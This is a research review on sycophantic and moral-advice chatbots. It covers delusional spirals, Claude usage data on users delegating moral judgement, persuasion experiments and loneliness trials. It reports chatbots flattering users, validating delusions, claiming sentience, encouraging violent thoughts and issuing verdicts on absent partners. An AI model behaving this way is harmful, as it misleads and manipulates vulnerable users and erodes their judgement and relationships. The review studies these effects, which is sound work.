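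The evidence on offloading thinking to AI is still thin. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) gathered 584 empirical papers, of which only 21 concerned AI. Those 21 relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. Some of the reviewed work links reliance on tools such as ChatGPT to poorer memory of the material, and some classroom evidence links it to less perseverance. The review looked only for harms, did not grade the studies' quality and relied on initial searches that ended in August 2025, so it can't show whether assistants do more harm than good overall.

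Findings of this kind are weak evidence about flattery. If students remember less of an essay that ChatGPT wrote for them, the cause could be that they did not write it, in which case a less agreeable ChatGPT would have had the same effect. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary both whether the assistant flatters and whether it does the work. Naveed and Fain's writing experiment partly separated them, because its assistants could only comment on drafts, not write them. People's emails improved by similar amounts with all four versions.

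Offloading and flattery could also reinforce each other, because someone who has stopped looking for objections themselves depends entirely on the assistant to raise them.

### Delusional spirals

In a delusional spiral, a person becomes confident of an outlandish belief over long conversations with a chatbot. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. According to Chandra and colleagues, who draw on reporting in the *New York Times*, Torres came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 such cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote.

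News reports often call this "AI psychosis", but *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that the cases mostly involve delusions, with few of the hallucinations or disordered thoughts that psychosis can also bring. It adds that nobody has yet established that chatbots cause these cases.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, which covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. In 37.5% of messages, chatbots told these users that they or their ideas had grand significance. In all but one person's logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. These are serious failures whether or not the chatbot caused the delusions.

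The paper's overall figure for sycophancy is less informative. The paper gives the share of chatbot messages with some sign of sycophancy as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another, and it counts summarising what the user has just said as a sign, although good therapists do that too. It also has no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so we can't tell from the logs whether flattery was more common in conversations that went wrong.

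Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to work out whether users were influencing chatbots, chatbots were influencing users, or both. They also had logs from 19 people, almost certainly the same ones, so the two papers are not independent evidence. They built a statistical model that uses earlier delusional messages to predict whether the next message will endorse a delusion, with the influence of each message fading over time. The model fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user than when it included only the user's influence on the chatbot.

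Users' effect on the chatbot was strong but brief, losing half its strength in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but faded more slowly, and after about two turns it was the larger of the two. Over a whole conversation, the strongest effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so.

This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but it only shows which messages came first. Somebody in the early stages of mania might stay up all night writing to a chatbot, and their messages might become more delusional by the hour whatever it replied. If the chatbot's replies reflected this change early, they would predict the user's later messages without having caused them. People have also built delusions around radio and television, which supplied the content without necessarily causing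 the illness. An experiment could settle whether the replies cause the delusions, but it would mean exposing vulnerable people to a chatbot that reinforces their delusions.

Simulations avoid this problem, but they leave out real people. In *Technological folie à deux*, a language model played a user who worried that colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch, and the researchers tracked how paranoid each side of the conversation became. This can show that two language models will escalate each other's suspicions, but a real person might go to lunch with the same colleagues the next day and find out that they had forgotten to invite them.

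Larger collections of cases are still hard to generalise from. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports, and in almost half of them chatbots had validated the delusions. Grandiose delusions were 1.7 times as common as paranoid ones. Flattery could explain this, since a chatbot that praises every idea is more likely to convince people that they are geniuses than that someone is plotting against them. But people having a delusion often don't recognise it, so those who report one are probably unusual. A list of cases also can't show how common the problem is, because it leaves out everyone who used a chatbot without harm.

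*DelusionEval* (2026) tested how current models responded to 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had been through a delusional spiral, and found that the models still showed behaviour typical of these spirals. Many of the histories probably already contain an older chatbot's encouragement, so the test is better at showing whether a model can get out of a bad conversation than whether it would start one.

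The best available evidence about cause might come from following users over time to see whether new cases become rarer when a company releases a less flattering model. OpenAI made such a change in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. But 81% of the conversations in the 19 users' logs were with GPT-4o and only 12% were with GPT-5, which was too few for the researchers to compare the two.

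## What happens when people let an assistant make moral judgements for them?

Some people ask an assistant for facts and arguments and then decide for themselves what is right, while others ask it to decide whether they are a good person, whether a partner is abusive or what to write to a sister after a row. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of delegation in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

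### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues distinguish three kinds of harm, using the example of someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest.

- **Reality distortion:** the assistant leads them to believe that the area is degraded scrubland, when in fact it is home to endangered species.
- **Value judgement distortion:** they know the facts and care about the forest, but the conversation pushes them, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first.
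- **Action distortion:** they know the facts and still want to protect the forest, but they are short of time and ask the assistant to write their public comment. The comment doesn't express their position.

Changing someone's mind does not necessarily distort their judgement. If the conversation helps this person realise that they care more about local jobs than they had admitted, their new judgement may be truer to their values. An assistant that pushed somebody who cares most about jobs into defending the forest would also be distorting their judgement.

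A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are or what they did afterwards, so the study mainly measures potential, meaning whether a conversation is the kind that could lead to distortion. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor. Even an excellent doctor has the potential to cause harm, because doctors control a patient's prescriptions and shape how the patient understands their illness. Similarly, the potential for value judgement distortion is moderate when a user regularly asks Claude to settle questions of right and wrong, and severe when they systematically hand over moral judgement, even if Claude's answers are wise.

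| What might be distorted | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Signs of distorted actions were slightly more common than severe potential for distortion because the researchers also looked for them in conversations with moderate potential. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Severe cases are rare, but at Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 with severe potential for value judgement distortion.

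The researchers found no confirmed cases of value judgement distortion, but this is only slightly reassuring, because they could detect it only if users recognised it and told Claude in the same conversation. People who have absorbed somebody else's moral judgement usually think of it as their own, and they might not question it for years.

### Verdicts on absent people

In the severe cases involving value judgements, Claude called users' partners "narcissistic" or "gaslighting", told users to leave them, and sometimes divided the blame for a dispute into percentages. It most often judged other people in the user's life, and next most often the user's own behaviour. Users nearly always asked for these judgements and seldom objected to them, although Claude had heard only one side.

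In conversations with potential for distorted actions, Claude often wrote personal messages for users to send. It gave some people trying to start or save a romance exact wording, emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours", and they came back for the next message. In about 50 conversations, users had sent such messages to partners, former partners or relatives, and many regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". People also regret messages they write themselves, and the study doesn't show whether they regret Claude's more often.

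These examples come from summaries that Claude wrote of groups of similar conversations, and the quoted phrases are illustrative rather than verbatim. Anthropic warns in its appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that such summaries sometimes "assume the worst" and should not be used to estimate how common a harm is. The rates in the table are more reliable because they come from a separate step in which Claude graded individual conversations and could answer "none". More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so an error of one level can mean that a mild case is graded as moderate.

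### Users' approval and the rise during 2025

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had adopted inauthentic judgements or taken actions that did not reflect their values. Part of this drop is due to the method, because the researchers counted regret as one of the signs. (This sample did contain some apparent cases of value judgement distortion.) Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

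This would be a problem if developers trained assistants directly on such ratings. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and picked those the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more replies changed little in how likely the selected ones were to take over. The preference model was thus better than one would expect from raw thumbs-up ratings, but it did little to discourage the behaviour.

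The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out at about that time, but the rise continued gradually over several months, so the new models can't fully explain it. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. People may also have left fewer ratings about basic mistakes as Claude made fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. Anthropic says it can't separate these explanations.

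### Can an assistant change what people think is right?

Early experiments showed that people readily follow a chatbot's moral advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a May 2023 experiment in which 1,269 people considered whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. When ChatGPT advised pushing and gave reasons, 70% judged it right to push, compared with 27% when it advised against it.

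Removing the reasons made no significant difference, with 77% and 23% judging it right. The results were also similar when participants thought the advice came from an unnamed "moral advisor". Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a painful dilemma. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how much each recommendation changed people's judgements. The replies came from the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, and later versions stopped taking sides on this dilemma.

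More recent experiments have tested whether such changes last. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) made two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as never using a person merely as a means, and the other from consequences, favouring whatever produces the most well-being overall. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them a third time, alone.

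Each chatbot strengthened the kind of moral thinking it argued for and left the other kind unchanged. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 in how much they relied on rules and by d = 0.98 in how much they relied on consequences. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, which are still medium-sized effects. By this measure, the gap shrank by about two-fifths for rules and a quarter for consequences, although Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight.

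The experiment had no neutral chatbot, but if people had changed only because they spent more time thinking about the dilemmas, the two groups would probably have changed in similar ways. A more serious concern is that people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and might have remembered their previous answers. In a second experiment, however, the effect carried over to people's evaluations of social and political policies.

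Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used situations closer to everyday life, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral each act was on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to make them more lenient about acts they had rated above 5 and stricter about those below 5. The ratings it tried to raise, which came from 26 people, went from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and averaged 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings it tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed for situations where people had talked to a neutral chatbot about something else.

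The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer again. The neutral conversations wouldn't reveal this drift, because the ratings for those situations already averaged near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation for the change in ratings. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so the researchers also conclude that participants did not notice the persuasion. That evidence is indirect, because people can like someone even when they notice that person trying to persuade them.

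Advice from other sources may undo some of these effects. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, advice from robots swayed people's moral choices as much as advice from humans did. But people often moved back towards their original preferences when they received different advice. A user who talks a problem over with friends as well as Claude may therefore be less affected than one who asks only Claude.

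Researchers told the chatbots in these experiments to push people in a particular direction. The results show that chatbots can change moral judgements for at least two weeks, but not how often ordinary assistants do so. They also don't show that the changes were distortions, because some of Lyu and colleagues' participants may have been persuaded by a good argument they hadn't heard before.

### Is the advice as good as an expert's?

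Readers often rate moral advice from AI as highly as advice from professionals. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4's answers to 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column, with the published answers of its writer, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They first gave GPT-4 one of the columns so that it could imitate the style. The 187 participants, who included business students, academics and clergy, found the two sets of answers about equally useful. When they had to choose without knowing who wrote which, they picked GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The figure for academics and clergy was 55.5%, but there were too few of them to distinguish this from an even split.

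Most people did not expect this. In a later experiment with 642 people, 73% of those who had seen only the dilemmas wanted advice from a human expert rather than an AI. Among those who read both answers, 53% found the human's more useful when the sources were labelled, compared with 46% when they were not. *A moral Turing test* found a similar gap between the answers people prefer and the ones they think they prefer. Its participants preferred AI-written justifications in more complex cases, but agreed more with justifications they believed a person had written.

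GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may well give better advice. But these ratings measure how useful the advice seems to a reader with no stake in the problem, not whether following it turns out well. In the 2025 audit described earlier, models endorsed users' actions about twice as often as human advisers did, and readers could easily find this leniency helpful. Newspaper dilemmas are also carefully written and edited, whereas a user describing a quarrel may leave out the details that matter most.

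### Does moral judgement weaken without practice?

Even if an assistant's advice is good, relying on it might make people worse at judging for themselves. The philosopher Shannon Vallor developed this argument in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), years before ChatGPT, discussing technologies such as military robots and robots that care for the elderly. Applied to AI assistants, the argument runs as follows:

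1. Moral judgement is a skill that people develop and keep through practice.
2. Assistants take over occasions on which people would have practised it.
3. People who rely on assistants therefore become worse at moral judgement.

The claim that moral judgement needs practice is plausible and very old. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) follows Aristotle in describing good judgement as mostly seeing a situation rightly, rather than applying rules to it. Someone with this skill notices, for example, that a friend who says "it's fine" is hurt. People can probably learn this only through experience.

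Direct evidence is scarce, however. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) reports three pilot studies in which structured exercises seemed to engage people's moral dispositions and connect their judgements to personal experience. This suggests that practice can be useful, but not that moral skill fades without it. Adults might rarely lose moral skill, just as they rarely lose their native language.

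Whether assistants displace practice depends on what people would have done otherwise. Someone who asks Claude for a verdict on a quarrel loses some practice if they would have thought hard about it or talked it through with a brother. They may gain some if they would have put it out of their mind, since they at least have to describe what happened. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, 22% of people mentioned that they had also sought support elsewhere, such as from family, friends or professionals. Others said they used AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Anthropic could not tell from the transcripts whom people would otherwise have asked. The users in *Who's in Charge?* who asked Claude what to write at every step of a relationship are the most likely to have lost practice.

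Delegation could also leave people with more energy for difficult decisions. Wood and Rebera, writing mainly about the military, treat judgement as a finite resource. If they are right, someone who lets an assistant word a routine apology to a client might have more patience for a difficult conversation at home. People might also get used to delegating, and nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger.

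Even if both premises are true, moral skill may not decline, because people may have more practice than they need. A parent who asks Claude about every dispute at work still has to settle arguments between the children at breakfast. Skill would decline only if people handed so many decisions to assistants that the remaining ones no longer gave them enough practice.

Research on other skills gives some reason for concern. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, describes deskilling as a gradual loss through disuse, in which each act of delegation may be reasonable but together they erode the skill. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a paper by Liu, Christian and colleagues titled *AI assistance reduces persistence and hurts independent performance*. But similar worries about earlier technologies have often proved excessive. Žnidarič and colleagues note that broad reviews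 find digital media's overall effect on cognitive performance is often trivial and fears of widespread "digital dementia" are greatly overstated.

Medicine is also an imperfect comparison. *AI as Teammate* calls deskilling the most visible of the failures it discusses, because doctors' scores fall on tests they used to pass. It also calls deskilling the easiest to fix in principle, by restoring the lost practice. No accepted test measures whether people have become worse at noticing that they hurt someone, so moral deskilling could go undetected. Restoring practice would also help less with people who never learned the skill, such as a teenager who has always asked an assistant how to answer an upset friend.

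No study appears to have tracked people's moral judgement over months of using an assistant and then tested it without the assistant. Moral deskilling is therefore a reasonable hypothesis with very little direct evidence for or against it.

It also matters whether the lost skill was worth keeping. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who use GPS have lost little by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. They think losing a skill takes away people's power only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Moral judgement meets that condition. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) distinguishes the practical harm of losing a skill, which depends on how often the technology fails, from the loss of something valuable in itself. Many people would put moral judgement in the second category too, because they want to understand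 why they owe a friend an apology as well as when to send one.

### Should an assistant answer "Am I in the wrong?"

An assistant that always agrees with users never corrects them, and one that rules on right and wrong may replace their judgement. An assistant can do both in the same reply. When Claude told users that their partners were toxic and that they should leave, it was taking the users' side and making the decision for them.

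Efforts to reduce flattery and efforts to reduce moral verdicts can work against each other. A developer who trains an assistant to challenge users more often may make it give more verdicts. If the developer then trains it to avoid verdicts, it may tell somebody who has been cruel to a friend that only they can decide what is right. The program that graded replies for Sharma and colleagues sometimes graded two replies with identical advice differently because one added something like "but you know best". That phrase leaves the decision to the user, but a sycophantic assistant would also use it.

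Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, so an assistant that substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. In their preference-model test, the grader counted a direct answer as disempowering when a user left a value judgement to the assistant. This seems too strict for some questions. A person who asks whether it is wrong to read a partner's messages in secret can hear "yes, probably", with reasons, and still make up their own mind. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't always harmful, and that safety should come first when a user is in acute crisis.

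The simplest argument for deference is that some advisers are right more often than we are. Suppose someone would get 70 out of 100 moral decisions right alone, and an adviser would get 80 right. Following the adviser every time would be better than deciding alone. But if the person could spot and correct half of the adviser's 20 mistakes, without rejecting any good advice, they would get 90 right. Their own judgement is therefore still valuable even though it is worse than the adviser's, and constant deference might weaken it.

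It's also unclear how to show that an assistant is right 80% of the time. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from one ethicist's answers. It could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, and medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole ethical frameworks. Modern assistants learn from far more people, but their advice still reflects particular values, and users may not know whose they are.

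Following good advice may not make someone a better person. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that AI makes it easier for people to act as if they had some special form of intelligence than to be truly enhanced. There is also little evidence so far that the advice makes people happier. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, and neither found lasting benefits for well-being.

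Some researchers therefore want assistants to ask questions instead of giving verdicts. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes proposals for a Socratic assistant that would help users examine a dilemma, challenge their assumptions and reason independently. Such an assistant might ask a user who had skipped a friend's wedding, "What do you think she made of your absence?" The question offers some correction by bringing up the friend's side, and it gives the user practice in working out the answer.

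One way to protect that practice is to have users think first. In *Why This and Not That?* (2026), 62 people facing a major life decision wrote down their thoughts until they had nothing to add, then talked to an assistant.

An assistant that asks questions still influences users, because it chooses what they think about. "What did she expect of you?" directs attention to the other person, while "Were you looking after yourself?" directs it to the user's own needs. Users may be less likely to notice this influence than that of a plain recommendation. Questions can also be evasive. If someone describes being hit by a partner, the assistant should tell them that it is wrong and where to get help, not just ask how they feel about it.

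It is too early to say whether asking questions works better than giving advice. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026), for example, compares two versions of an assistant that both prompt reflection and avoid telling people what to do. A more useful experiment would compare such an assistant with one that gives a reasoned opinion, then measure how well each group of users handles a new dilemma on their own.

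## Do flattering assistants change how people value friends and family?

People who take a family quarrel to an assistant could often have taken it to a friend. If the assistant is always understanding, talking to the friend may start to seem like hard work, even if the friend gives better advice. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, including the three-week trial mentioned earlier. They found small changes in how people felt about their social lives, but no measurable change in how much time they spent with others.

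### How the three assistants worked

All the assistants in these studies ran on the same version of GPT-4o, with the same instructions about tone and format. They differed only in how they responded to the user's views.

The sycophantic assistant had hidden instructions to agree with users and support their reasoning. The neutral assistant gave ordinary replies with any validating language removed. The challenging assistant had the same instructions as the neutral one, plus a made-up exchange, hidden from participants, in which the user asked it to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning.

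The main comparison is between the flattering and neutral assistants, so criticism from an assistant can't explain the results. But the neutral assistant was more impartial than most products, which already flatter people to some extent. The studies therefore can't show what would happen if existing assistants became more flattering.

### After one conversation

In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated the support they would want, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted much more understanding and care (d = 0.77) and more validation (d = 0.64) from someone close to them than from an AI, but about the same amount of practical advice.

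In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with an assistant. Those who used the sycophantic version felt more understood and cared for than those who used the neutral one (d = 0.54). They also felt more validated, but they didn't feel they got more practical help. Flattery thus provides the kind of support that people would rather get from friends.

In the third study, each of the 592 participants named somebody they would normally go to for advice, talked to an assistant, then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. After talking to the sycophantic assistant, people expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were larger when the person named was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

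These were predictions, and participants might have found the real conversation as easy as ever. Feeling that they have talked enough can also be good for people, if the problem is solved and a tired friend can rest. Skipping the conversation matters more when the other person would have disagreed. If an assistant approves of someone's decision to cut off an old friend, that person may never discuss it with their partner, who would have asked whether they had tried talking to the friend.

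### Three weeks of advice

For the fourth study, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited people who matched the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. The 1,364 participants either had 12 conversations with one of the three assistants or belonged to a control group that only filled in surveys at the start and end.

Participants with an assistant chose from 16 topics, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked situations in which the user's behaviour might be unwise, so that flattery could do harm. The effects might be smaller in everyday use, because tasks such as helping with a spreadsheet give an assistant less opportunity to flatter.

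The table compares people who used the sycophantic assistant with those who used the neutral one.

| Outcome | Difference (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for asking close friends and family, rather than the assistant, for advice | 0.19 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Time spent with others | 0.03 lower | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
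| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |

The first result is a difference of 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. It seems more likely that people's preference for friends and family weakened because they thought more of the assistant than because they thought less of friends and family. People with the neutral assistant felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the assistant, compared with 0.13 points for people with the sycophantic one. The two groups felt about equally understood by other people, so most of the change seems to be in how they saw the assistant.

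The lower satisfaction described earlier, a gap of 0.19 points, is more direct evidence that people came to value their social lives less, but it is also less certain. The team had planned to analyse satisfaction, but only as an exploratory outcome. Of the four outcomes it had named as primary, only the preference for advice changed significantly. The published comparison is also between two assistants, so it can't show whether people using the sycophantic one were less satisfied than they would have been with no assistant.

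With about 340 people in each group, the trial would usually have missed a true effect as small as d = 0.1 on the other outcomes. Being less satisfied with friends is also different from caring less about them.

The change in preference appeared early and then persisted, although the paper's title says that human interaction feels less satisfying "over time". People did feel increasingly understood by their assistant, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version, even though the assistants remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. Three weeks is too short to tell whether effects on friendships would grow or fade over a year.

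### Why were people less satisfied?

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people were comparing their friends with the assistant. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Here, that step is the gap between how understood people felt by others and by the assistant. The estimate multiplies two quantities:

indirect effect = effect of the assistant on the gap × association between the gap and satisfaction

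This came to 0.079 points, or 41% of the 0.19-point difference in satisfaction. After the researchers accounted for the gap, the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups. The researchers assigned the assistants at random, so the sycophantic one very probably caused the smaller gap, but they could not randomise the gap itself. Someone whose friends let them down that week would feel less understood by people, which makes the gap smaller, and less satisfied with their social life, whatever the assistant had said. The gap also partly measures how people feel about their friends, so we would expect it to predict satisfaction. Feeling understood by the assistant did not explain the drop on its own.

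In a similar analysis, the team examined why people became more inclined to ask the assistant for advice. Feeling understood accounted for 59% of the effect, finding the conversations helpful for 48% and being in a better mood for 34%. These figures add up to 141%, so the three explanations overlap.

Another possible explanation is that flattery gives people a worse opinion of those they have quarrelled with, but the team's separate study of 1,099 people found no sign of this after one conversation.

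### Do people choose the flattering assistant?

In the last study, 500 people had a short chat with each of the three assistants, without knowing which was which, then picked the one they most wanted to continue talking to. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic assistant, when about a third would have done so by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said its advice was the most objective.

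Almost half of the participants chose a less flattering assistant, but the result still suggests that many users would end up with a flattering one if they could pick its style. However, each chat had only three turns, so participants were choosing on first impressions, which can be misleading.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user, for example through jokes, simulated emotions or claims to have had its own experiences. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

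### Attachment without better health

Kirk and colleagues' trial is probably the closest to a second long-term test of sycophancy, though it varied a slightly different behaviour, relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking chatbot can say that it enjoys your company and still tell you that you treated your brother badly. The researchers controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that they could add or subtract to make the chatbot more or less relationship-seeking.

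People became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions even as the appeal faded. They reported more sadness when conversations ended (by 6 points out of 100) and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future (by 5.8 points). But their social health (a measure combining loneliness and social connection) and emotional health were no better or worse than with the colder versions.

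Attachment was strongest with moderately relationship-seeking versions of the assistant, and people liked the most extreme version less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment. If flattery works similarly, a moderately flattering assistant might affect friendships more than an extremely flattering one, but nobody seems to have tested this.

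As the weeks went by, people felt more understood by the sycophantic and neutral assistants in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, but less understood by all the chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The results may differ because the teams used different models and half of Kirk and colleagues' participants discussed politics rather than their own lives.

A shorter trial at Google DeepMind measured more directly how comfortable people were seeking advice from others. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version could draw on earlier conversations, another had the participant's answers to a long survey, and a third had no personal information. People who used the first or third version became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Those whose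 chatbot had their survey answers showed no such decline for friends or experts.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot using survey answers seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a person. This is a guess, and the difference between this version and the one without personal information narrowly missed statistical significance for friends. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so five days of answering questions about their relationships, rather than the chatbot, might have made people more hesitant to ask for advice.

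### Can a chatbot ease loneliness?

Talking to a chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that companion apps relieved loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises earlier research in which a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. It also describes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness companion had better emotional and general well-being than those not given it.

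Other trials have found less benefit. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment with 296 new university students. Every day for two weeks, they texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The comparison somewhat favoured texting a student, though, because the pairs had met briefly face to face and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, told 404 Media that people do report feeling better right after a chat with AI, which may be why single conversations look more helpful than two weeks of them.

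In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with the companion Replika or playing word games. After 21 days, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships, but the study was probably too small to detect effects of the size Ibrahim and colleagues found. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more.

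The evidence is even less certain for older adults. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three trials with 190 participants in total. The average effect was a fairly large reduction in loneliness, but the confidence interval runs from a very large reduction to a large increase.

Good advice could also improve people's lives without making them less lonely. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About 75% of those who discussed their health, career or relationships later said they had followed its advice. But two to three weeks after the conversation, their well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted about their hobbies.

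### Does AI take time away from other people?

The best-known study of heavy use is a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. They did not vary how sycophantic the chatbot was.

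In a four-week study by Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, and someone whose partner had just moved out might feel lonely and talk to ChatGPT more as a result. On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out other causes, such as holidays.

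The study gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of prompting people to take breaks during very long conversations. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company didn't act on the suggestion until months later.

Studies that follow people for a year also leave cause and effect unclear. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Increased use of chatbots for company predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected on the broader measure went on to use chatbots more. Chatbot use may therefore result from loneliness as well as contribute to it.

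*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. Those who were most involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and people who spent less time with others in person had lower well-being. All three things were measured in the second survey, so it is unclear which came first. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered that survey, and they may differ from those who dropped out.

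*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that avoids much of this problem. The researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked the most common ones. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended. The time they spent working did not change significantly.

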